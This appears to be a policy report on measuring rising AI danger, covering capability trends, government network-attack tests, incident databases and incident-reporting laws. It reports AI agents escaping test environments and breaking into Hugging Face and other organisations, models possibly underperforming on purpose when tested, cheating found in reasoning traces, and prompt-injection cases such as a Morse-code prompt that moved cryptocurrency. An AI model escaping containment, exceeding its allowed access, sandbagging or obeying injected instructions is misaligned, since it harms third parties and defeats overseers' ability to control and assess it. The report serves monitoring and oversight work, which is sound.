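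*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the longest time horizon among public models at 27 hours, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the longest was about an hour. The paper estimates that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months, compared with every seven months in METR's original paper (2025).

With a doubling time, a government can correct an old figure for its age:

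understatement = 2^(age in months ÷ doubling time in months)

If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a figure six months old is too low by a factor of 2^(6 ÷ 3.6), or about 3.2. If the best model had a horizon of 27 hours six months ago, today's best model should have one of about 86 hours. A figure a year old would be too low by a factor of 10. With the old doubling time of seven months, the six-month factor would be only 1.8, so an agency that still used the old trend would underestimate how quickly its data go out of date.

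The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the human times were consistently too high or too low by as much as individual people differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, putting the 27-hour figure anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The measurement is too imprecise for a law that imposes duties at exactly 24 hours.

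Doublings of the time horizon aren't all equally hard either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* found that four reasonable curves fitted METR's earlier data equally well but gave very different forecasts. The doubling time is good enough to update a figure from last spring, but it is a poor basis for predicting 2030.

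These scores seem to overstate how well models do real work. Using internal data from OpenAI and Google, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimated that horizons at 80% success were 33 times as long on benchmarks as on OpenAI's work, and 41 times as long as on Google's. The ratios are rough because Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from a general capability index, and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. Other evidence also suggests a gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's staff, and none met the standard Epoch expects of employees. METR asked models to design new AI tests, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

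This is less reassuring about hacking than about office work. Epoch AI found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can train a model on millions of attempts. Success at hacking is often just as easy to check, because the attacker either gets into the system or doesn't. METR's scores may therefore exaggerate how soon AI could run a marketing department but be a more accurate guide to how soon it could break into computer systems.

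### The network attack tests

The AI Security Institute's tests come closest to measuring the event in question. Each gives an AI agent a foothold in a simulated company network and measures how far it gets. The main results from April to December 2026 were:

| Network | Model | Complete attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones: small, weakly defended, 32 steps | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 |
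| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower: industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy: hardened company network | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The second and third rows come from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. They also show that a test result applies only to the version of the model tested, because a developer can double the success rate without changing the model's name.

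The institute spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour the institute hadn't seen in its earlier networks.

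Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was on watch, the testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, and a set-up error gave it a head start. The result therefore doesn't show that anyone with a subscription can break into a bank. Switching off the safeguards was still the right choice for monitoring, because criminals may find ways round them and an equally capable open-weight model may have no lasting safeguards.

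Zero Energy measured a jump from nothing to everything, but the underlying change was probably more gradual. The security company Irregular gave the same two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, a set of graded challenges on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports these success rates:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
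| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

On this scale GPT-5.6 Sol already had some ability, and even GPT-6 Astra was still one level below the top. In the April test, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, also showed partial ability. It never finished The Last Ones but completed an average of 16 of its 32 steps, while Mythos Preview averaged 22, according to the AI Security Institute. Partial scores are the more useful leading indicator because they can rise before any model completes an attack.

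Forecasts from earlier tests were too low. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI could do was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the earlier projections as well, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Task length grows 2.8-fold in a year if it doubles every 8 months, and 5.9-fold if it doubles every 4.7 months. A ministry that had planned its defences around the first estimate would have run short of time within months.

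### From first appearance to wide availability

Most criminals can't use a capability on the day a developer first has it. The developer may keep the model internal, and then sell it with safeguards. Those barriers matter much less once an open-weight model can do the same, because anyone can remove its safeguards. The simplest estimate of when that happens is:

date of wide availability = release of the first capable closed model + open-weight lag

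The AI Security Institute measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as a new open-weight one and comparing their release dates. On 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 (June 2026) performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), a lag of 4 months. On simulated networks, it matched Opus 4.5 (November 2025), a lag of about 7 months. The institute trusts the second comparison less because it has far fewer networks than tasks. But only 8 of the 70 tasks were at expert level, so the 4-month estimate also rests on little evidence about the skills that matter most.

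Here is the estimate for Zero Energy, starting from the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra:

| Step | Date |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra | Mid-November 2026 |
| The AI Security Institute publishes its results | 1 December 2026 |
| Open-weight equivalent, with a lag of 4 to 7 months | Mid-March to mid-June 2027 |
| Open-weight equivalent, with the longest 2025 lag of 10 months | Mid-September 2027 |

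A hospital that learned of the danger on 1 December would have 3.5 to 9.5 months to improve its defences. Pre-release test results would give it more time. METR assessed Mythos 5.2 before its launch. If officials had learned about GPT-6.2 Astra equally far ahead of its launch, they would have known around the start of October, about two months before the institute published its results.

The estimate should count from the release of the older GPT-6 Astra, which also beat the network, and this brings the dates forward. The institute says its testing probably underestimates open-weight models slightly because it didn't tune its set-up for them, so the true lag is probably shorter. The lag could be longer if open-weight developers struggle to repeat the largest jumps, or leave out hacking data as Moonshot says it did. Criminals might not need to wait at all if they can trick or steal their way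 into a closed model. A government should publish a range of dates and revise it whenever someone tests a new open-weight model.

Cost helps to estimate what happens next. The relevant figure includes failures:

cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

An attack that costs $85 to attempt and works one time in five costs $425 per success. For Zero Energy, the typical cost fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and the typical time fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4. Both models succeeded in every completed run, so the improvement showed in cost and time but could not show in the success rate.

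Open-weight models can make attacks cheaper still. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. For those tasks, a criminal could try about 45 targets with V4-Pro for the cost of one with Opus 4.5. The comparison doesn't show that a whole attack would be that much cheaper, because it leaves out tasks that V4-Pro can't reliably do.

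Measures of adoption, misuse and harm are mostly coincident or lagging indicators. Business surveys and developers' records can show how many firms use AI agents, but not which users are criminals. Detected misuse is more direct evidence and can come early, as the espionage campaign of autumn 2025 did. Payroll data and counts of newly found software vulnerabilities reflect many things besides AI. These indicators are still needed to check whether the leading ones predicted anything.

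### Why a test can miss a danger

A test stops being informative when models solve all of it, which researchers call saturation. By May 2026, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks, and it needed new ones before it could report 27 hours in November. If hacking ability grows as fast as METR's horizon, it would increase 2.6 times in the five months it took to build Zero Energy. A test twice as hard as the best model could manage when work began would be too easy by the time it opened. An agency therefore needs to start building the next test before models have solved the current one, and to include levels that no model is close to passing, like Irregular's Elite challenges.

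An AI model may also recognise that it is being tested, and could do badly on purpose if a good score would lead to restrictions. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only while they lasted. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR used AI to search the model's written reasoning for signs that it was holding back. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concluded that GPT-5 probably wasn't doing so strategically, but the search also found many cases of cheating, which makes a model look better than it is. Reading the reasoning helps only if the model writes down what drives its behaviour. Monitors should also compare test results with what the model does in ordinary use, where it has less reason to suspect a test.

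The most ordinary problem is weak elicitation, which means that testers don't get a model's best performance. They may use poor tools, write unclear instructions or stop too soon. When the institute estimated a 4.7-month doubling time, it limited models to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that they read and write. In its network tests, it allowed up to 100 million. A patient attacker with money could use even more. Testing a model properly also takes time. METR needs at least one to two weeks for each model, and in May it still had no time horizon for GPT-5.5, which had finished The Last Ones in April.

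Saturation, deliberate underperformance and weak elicitation all make a model look less capable than it is. A clean success in a well-checked test proves that the ability exists, but a failure shows only that these testers didn't find it with this budget. An agency should therefore report a failed attack with the number of attempts, the money spent and the tools the model had, so that readers can judge how hard the testers tried.

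## Can today's AI incident databases show whether danger is rising?

Real incidents are a useful check on capability tests because they can happen in ways no tester thought to try. Some laws make companies report serious incidents to governments, but they are narrow and don't require anyone to publish the reports. Most of what the public knows about AI incidents comes from databases that collect cases from the press.

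### The four main collections

Anyone can send a report to the AI Incident Database (AIID). Most reports are news articles, and human editors group those about the same event into one numbered incident. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found that just 123 named contributors had sent in 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions.

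An incident in the AI Incident Database (AIID) is an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played an important part. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened without the AI. It is a near harm if a robot thrashes about until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, because the safeguard worked.

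AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also relies on human curators and public sources. It covers a wider range of technology than the AIID and accepts controversies as well as incidents. Its curators sort entries by risk, harm, sector, type of system and governance, according to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026).

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is largely automatic. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service scans more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. One AI model discards events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm. The models then classify the individual articles, and each event gets the most common label among its articles.

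The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses an AI model to sort the AIID's incidents by cause, type of risk and severity. It collects no cases of its own.

| Collection | Source material | What it includes | Who classifies the cases | A major gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIID | Public submissions, mostly news articles | Alleged harms and near harms | Human editors | Depends on what a small group of contributors notices |
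| AIAAIC | Public sources | Incidents and controversies | Human curators | Relies mostly on English-language sources |
| AIM | International news | Harms and plausible future harms | AI models | Later coverage can create duplicates |
| MIT tracker | AIID records | The same cases as the AIID | An AI model | Has all the AIID's gaps |

*How is AI harming us?*, from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, reports that the AI Incident Database's numbering reached 1,618 at the end of July 2026 and that the tracker covers about 1,600 of those incidents. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) listed about 18,712 incidents and hazards by the end of October. Part of the difference is that AIM counts a lot of ordinary news as hazards, such as Poland's purchase of military drones, which has led to no reported harm. AIM's incident label is also unreliable, since it was given to an experiment in which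 an AI agent guided an injection into a live mouse's brain, again with no reported harm.

The OECD has proposed a common reporting framework, a standard set of questions about each incident, to make records from different countries comparable. AIM's records already use some of the framework's fields, such as the country, the industry and the people affected. AI models fill these in from news articles, and the OECD is developing a way for people to submit incidents directly. A shared form would make it easier to merge databases and find duplicates. But answers would still be missing when the person filling in the form didn't know them. AIM's public records also have no field for how many people used the system.

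### How a blocked ambulance became Incident 1543

On 1 March 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi reportedly obstructed an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. The AIID lists this as Incident 1543.

An event has to pass six filters to reach a database, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Someone has to notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, and make a record that survives. The record then has to reach someone who will report it, the database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition. The Austin case was likely to pass most of these filters, because a driverless taxi obviously involves AI and a mass shooting attracts reporters. Even so, the AIID took at least two months to add it.

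The false murder tip in Philadelphia shows how easily a less visible case can go unrecorded. The police website treated the tip as spam, and the public might never have heard of it if Anthropic hadn't found it.

News coverage can also turn one event into several records. If a regulator opened an investigation three weeks after an ambulance was blocked, AIID editors would attach the news to the existing incident. The OECD warns that AIM will probably treat later articles as a separate event, because it collects articles for only four days after an event.

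Duplicates can contradict each other. In October 2026, hackers stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. AIM classifies one record of the theft as an incident in which the hackers used AI. It classifies another, about Elon Musk's reaction, as a hazard, with an explanation that attributes the theft to humans "with no AI involvement".

Mengesha and colleagues searched AIM for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching records from 2024 and 77 from 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles on the subject, one individual case remained from 2024 and three from 2025. Records rose almost tenfold, but there were too few separate cases to establish any trend.

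The AI Incident Database had 12 matching records from 2025, and an AI model estimated that they represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Nearly all of the estimated harms came from two records, one based on an OpenAI statement about how many users showed signs of suicidal thoughts and the other on an assessment of harmful chatbot characters. The total therefore depends heavily on whether a researcher counts records or estimated harms.

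### Whose harms reach the news

Databases built on news are best at finding sudden, dramatic harms to people whom English-speaking reporters can easily reach. They may record an incident within days when a chatbot tells a teenager something shocking, but entirely miss a credit-scoring system that overcharges people in certain postcodes, because no single customer can see the pattern.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) studied 1,331 incidents involving children from the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM. It warns that slow harms, such as growing emotional dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce an event that anyone can report. Every case came through an adult or an institution, such as a journalist or a regulator, so the collection contains no accounts directly from children.

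Famous companies attract more coverage too. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 incidents with companies' financial filings, linked OpenAI to more incidents than any company in its sample of SEC-registered firms except Alphabet, Google's parent. Both companies have an enormous number of users, and reporters watch them closely, so their high counts may not mean that their products are unusually dangerous.

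An editor's interests can affect incident counts as much as a reporter's. Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that the AIID added 148 incidents from May to July 2026. Judging by the incident numbers, it had added 109 in the previous three months. But Atherton had become interested in faked election videos in Kosovo and worked backwards through the local news. At least 15 of the 148 incidents came from Kosovo, equal to more than a third of the increase. Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people, also accounted for 14 of the 25 incidents in the political influence category.

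Many of the other new records also covered older incidents. Of the first 122 incidents in the batch, only about a third have dates between May and July, and one dates from 2020. Several notable incidents with AI agents in late July were left for the next batch. Atherton says that such clusters don't measure how often harms occur. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that counts for past years also keep changing. The count for the latest year is provisional, like the first jobs figures, but nobody knows when it will be complete.

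### Can people or AI models agree on severity?

An agency might try to avoid these problems by counting only severe incidents, but it would then need severity ratings that different people could reproduce. *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (MIT AI Incident Tracker, 2026) describes a small test of reproducibility. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports on 10 incidents and rated the severity of each for 10 types of harm, such as physical injury or financial loss.

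The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. It penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The two expert reviewers scored 0.31 for severity, which researchers usually call "fair". Several AI models matched or beat that low score when the team compared the models' ratings with those the reviewers settled on after discussion.

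Four of the eight models did worse than chance on another question, the risk level under the European Union's AI Act. The team then used an AI model to study the errors and rewrite the instructions. With the new instructions, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched or exceeded the human level of agreement on every question. But the team tested the instructions on the same 10 incidents it had used to improve them, so the score may be too high. The researchers plan a larger study with separate test cases.

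If a government set an alarm at 20 severe incidents a month, a change of reviewer could trigger it. A scale based on facts, such as deaths, days of lost service or money stolen, would leave less to judgement, but it would still depend on reporters finding out those facts.

### Four reasons for a rising count

In September 2024 the AIID held just over 750 incidents, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). It roughly doubled in under two years. AI may have become more harmful, but people may also have used it more, reporters may have paid more attention, or companies and victims may have become better at recognising harm from AI. These explanations fit into one equation:

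reports = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms that reach the database

The number of recorded incidents can rise because AI is used more, because systems have become more dangerous, or because incidents get more attention or are detected better. The count alone can't show which of these changed.

Suppose reports double in a year while use triples:

| | First year | Second year |
| --- | --- | --- |
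| Reports | 100 | 200 |
| Uses | 10 million | 30 million |
| Reports per million uses | 10 | 6.7 |

Reports per use fall by a third, so each use seems safer. But total reported harm still doubles, which matters to victims and to the hospitals or police who help them.

That conclusion depends on the share of harms that reach the database. Suppose the share was 10% in the first year and 5% in the second, because reporters lost interest in a familiar type of story. The 100 reports would then represent 1,000 harms and the 200 reports 4,000, and the true rate would have risen by a third, from 100 to 133 harms per million uses. The same reports and usage figures are therefore consistent with the technology becoming either safer or more dangerous.

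The share of incidents that get reported might well fall. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes two opposing biases in the AI Incident Database (AIID): excitement about AI brings in more reports, while familiarity makes each incident less newsworthy. It suggests that the second effect is probably much stronger. Reports from AI companies have a different problem, because a company that invests more in finding misuse will report more of it.

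Aviation shows how a good denominator can reveal a trend. According to the AI Incident Database website, air travel deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. A simple count of deaths would show much less improvement, because people now fly much more.

Some AI systems have a similar measure. Mengesha and colleagues cite Waymo's announcements that its driverless cars had covered 100 million miles by July 2025 and more than 200 million by February 2026. The cars therefore drove about as far in those seven months as in all the years before, so even at a constant accident rate, we would expect the total number of accidents to roughly double.

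### An attempt to measure harm per use

For most AI systems, researchers have to estimate use from limited evidence. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how many conversations in America involved people seeking support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. They wanted to know how often the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them.

They started with OpenAI's figure that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied that rate to the estimated number of Americans using any chatbot. To estimate the share of bad responses, they used OpenAI's tests of its models, which implied that about 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in the next two months and 8% after that.

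| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% | Down by almost half |

By these estimates, chatbots became safer per conversation while the total number of bad responses grew. A news database would have shown only the increase in cases.

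This result depends more on Mengesha and colleagues' assumptions than it appears to. They assumed that the same 0.15% of users were at risk throughout, so all the growth in conversations comes from growth in users. All the improvement in safety comes from OpenAI's tests, which they applied to every other company's chatbots too. But ChatGPT's share of users was falling at the time, and companion apps popular with teenagers may have been much less safe. When the researchers allowed for rough errors in their four estimates, they found a 59% probability that harm per use had fallen while use grew. They couldn't classify the trend in another 32% of cases.

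The method works even less well for deliberate attacks. It could not classify the trend in either cyberattacks or deepfake scams, because attackers don't reveal how often they use AI and most failed attacks go unreported. Incident databases are therefore especially weak for monitoring one of the dangers governments most want to track.

### The surge in software vulnerabilities

Between January and mid-November 2026, people recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities (flaws that attackers could use to break into a system), over twice the total for all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, according to the French technology site Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026).

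Better detection is an obvious explanation for the rise. Most of these flaws probably existed before anyone recorded them, and finding one lets the software's maker fix it. A higher count can therefore be good news, just as a hospital that screens more people for cancer finds more tumours without making anyone ill.

The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%. If the share really was the same in both years, the number of exploited flaws doubled along with the total, since 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400 flaws and 1.4% of the 2025 total is fewer than 700. If AI had only uncovered old flaws that no attacker cared about, we would expect the share to fall.

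Even so, this doesn't show that attacks doubled. Security firms may have become better at noticing when attackers use a flaw, and one exploited flaw might affect a single company while another affects ten thousand. To track the danger, an agency would need to know how many organisations attackers had broken into and how much damage they did. It could also track how long software makers take to fix each flaw, because slower fixes give attackers more time.

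### What the databases are good at finding

The databases are much better at revealing new kinds of failure, since a single case can be enough. In May 2026, someone reportedly used a prompt in Morse code to get a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok to transfer $200,000 in cryptocurrency. In the same month, a petition to a Brazilian labour court reportedly contained hidden instructions meant to manipulate an AI tool called Galileu. A bank or court that reads these records can check whether its own systems would follow such instructions, without knowing how often the trick is used elsewhere.

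The records also give the public a history that companies can't quietly edit. The search in Kosovo spoiled any comparison between quarters, but it preserved cases that the international press had mostly ignored. Researchers can check the original articles to see what was only an allegation, and reclassify the cases as they learn more.

Large changes in the mix of incidents can be informative. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) cites a 2021 analysis of 169 incidents, which found that 95% involved no attacker. In the MIT AI Incident Tracker, fraud and manipulation made up a growing share of incidents every year from 2021 to 2025, and about half of all reported incidents involve systems that generate images, video or voices. Changes in which incidents people choose to report probably explain some of this shift, but it is large and fits the arrival of cheap tools for making convincing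 fakes.

The records often contain too little detail for engineers. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that insulted minority groups. One classification listed the cause as "distributional bias", which doesn't identify the part of the system to repair. *The Agent Incident Registry* proposes a database for AI agents that requires information about how each failure happened, which someone outside the company may not be able to supply.

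The AIID's definition of an incident also excludes some of the earliest evidence of danger. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that in 2026 researchers at the University of Toronto showed that AI models anyone can run locally could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The AIID normally classes a demonstration without a victim as an "issue" rather than an incident. It already had a backlog of issues by 2022, according to *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022). Keeping issues out of the incident count makes sense, but a government looking for early warnings should read them too.

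### What a trend alarm would need

At present, a rise in any of these databases' totals would be a poor reason to sound an alarm. A more useful count would cover one type of harm, use the same sources every month and be published with a measure of how much AI is used. OECD staff could, for example, have people check a random sample of AIM's records each month for duplicates and false incidents. If 40 out of 200 records were genuine and separate incidents, staff could estimate that about a fifth of that month's records were.

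Sampling news records can't reveal harms that never reached the news. For common or private harms, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys of the public and data from the companies that run the systems. An agency could also compare two lists of cases, a method that epidemiologists call capture-recapture. If hospitals know of 60 cases, police know of 40 and 20 appear on both lists, the estimated total is:

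60 × 40 ÷ 20 = 120

Estimating the total number of cases from the overlap between two lists works only if appearing on one list doesn't make a case more likely to appear on the other. The AIID and AIM don't meet this condition, because both rely on the news. Their overlap would be too large, so the estimated total would be too small.

Other proposals would bring in cases that reporters miss. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) suggests a mandatory federal database, an anonymous channel for engineers and whistleblowers, and links between incident reports and public registers of AI systems. Matias and Zhang want reports from businesses throughout the supply chain, partly because the developer of an open-weight model can't see what people do with it. They also want common standards for reporting and investigating incidents.

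These changes would raise the count even if AI became no more dangerous. An agency that opened an anonymous channel in January should expect more reports in February, and it would need to count the anonymous reports separately until it had a new baseline.

A national monitor could use today's databases sooner for alarms that respond to a single event. It could list a few events that would matter even if they happened once, such as an AI agent shutting down a hospital's computers without being told to. AIM could search the news for these events every day, and people could check each match before raising an alarm. The AIID's editors already do that kind of checking, but the delay would have to shrink from months to hours.

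## Which AI incidents must companies report to governments?

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California makes AI developers report critical safety incidents, but state officials said this one didn't meet the threshold. OpenAI did notify the European Union, and lawyers still disagree about whether it had to.

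Anyone monitoring AI would want to know about such a case, because the next escape could do much more damage. But most reporting laws apply only after an AI system has done serious harm, so the reports are a lagging indicator.

### The laws in California, New York, Illinois and the EU

In July 2025, only China and the EU had rules requiring companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California's SB 53 has required reports since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 will require them from the start of 2027.

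| Law | Who must report | What counts | Deadline | Who receives the report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | "Critical safety incidents", most of which involve death, injury or catastrophe | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or an authority such as the police for 24-hour reports |
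| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Essentially the same as in California | 72 hours | State authorities |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | "Serious incidents", a somewhat wider category | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

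SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

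A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain type, such as an AI model helping to make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

Only the fourth kind of incident can warn officials before anyone gets hurt. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition. The two states set a shorter deadline, so officials will hear about the same narrow set of events up to 12 days sooner.

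A deadline's usefulness also depends on the company's own monitoring. Under SB 53, as published on the legal site Counsel Stack, the 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false tip that its model sent to the Philadelphia police, and no reporting deadline would have shortened that delay.

The EU's definition, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), is wider. It covers an AI malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Companies complain that many of these terms are vague. The duty also applies to more developers, because the act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's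 threshold.

The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". A first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for the other harms. The deadlines run from when the company learns that its model was involved. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Cybersecurity breaches have a shorter deadline than deaths, perhaps because a network attack may still be under way after five days and officials may be able to limit the damage.

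The act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, such as some that employers use to screen job applicants. Providers of these systems report to national market surveillance authorities, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025). To get a full European count, an agency would therefore have to combine the AI Office's reports with those from every member state.

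### What the public will see

The public will learn much less than officials do. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law, but its Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymous, combined information. The state's listing, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, gives a first due date of 1 January 2027. New York's new office will also report annually. The EU act doesn't require the AI Office to publish the reports it receives.

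California's first annual report may contain very little. Fischer and Presta write that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the states' definition. Yet Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all said their models had escaped from tests and hacked real organisations or websites during the summer. If the report lists no incidents, readers could easily assume that little happened, rather than that the threshold for reporting is high.

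From 2028, Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors might find incidents that a company missed or decided not to report.

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face breach?

California did not require OpenAI to report the incident. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody died or was injured, and nobody has reported damage anywhere near $1 billion. The fourth kind of incident leaves the most room for argument because it requires no injury. But breaking into another company isn't enough by itself, and officials would also have needed evidence that the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls and that this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

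OpenAI filed a report with the AI Office, but Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, questions whether the EU AI Act required one. A company may file a report only as a precaution.

Fischer and Presta object that the breach arguably falls outside the act's definition of a serious incident, because it caused no death or injury, no disruption of critical infrastructure, no breach of fundamental rights and no serious harm to property. The European Commission's guidelines include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, but they aren't binding. The code of practice is also voluntary, though its five-day deadline suggests that its drafters expected companies to report serious breaches.

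*AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that other lawyers argue the act didn't apply at all, because it exempts research and testing. The exemption covers work on a model before it goes on the market, but excludes testing in real-world conditions. The Hugging Face breach fits neither description well, because OpenAI meant the test to stay inside a closed environment, but the agents ended up on another company's servers. It would be strange for a developer to avoid the law because it failed to contain a test, but a court might still read the exemption that way.

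By contrast, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable, but warn that future incidents may not be. Even if they are right about this case, this uncertainty is a serious weakness in a warning system, because a company has to decide within days whether it must report, and lawyers were still arguing about the Hugging Face breach three months later.

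OpenAI seems to have read the duty narrowly in other cases. Independent security researchers said that its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. The Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report about it (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it couldn't confirm claims that they had tried to exploit security flaws. OpenAI also didn't report a case in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. Neither incident seems as serious as the Hugging Face breach, but reports of both could have helped officials notice that agents were straying outside their tasks.

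The AI Office has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information because it judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The inquiry covers the Hugging Face breach and the break-ins by Anthropic's models at three other organisations. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), it raises the question of whether the act covers models that escape from tests. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August, so there are no precedents.

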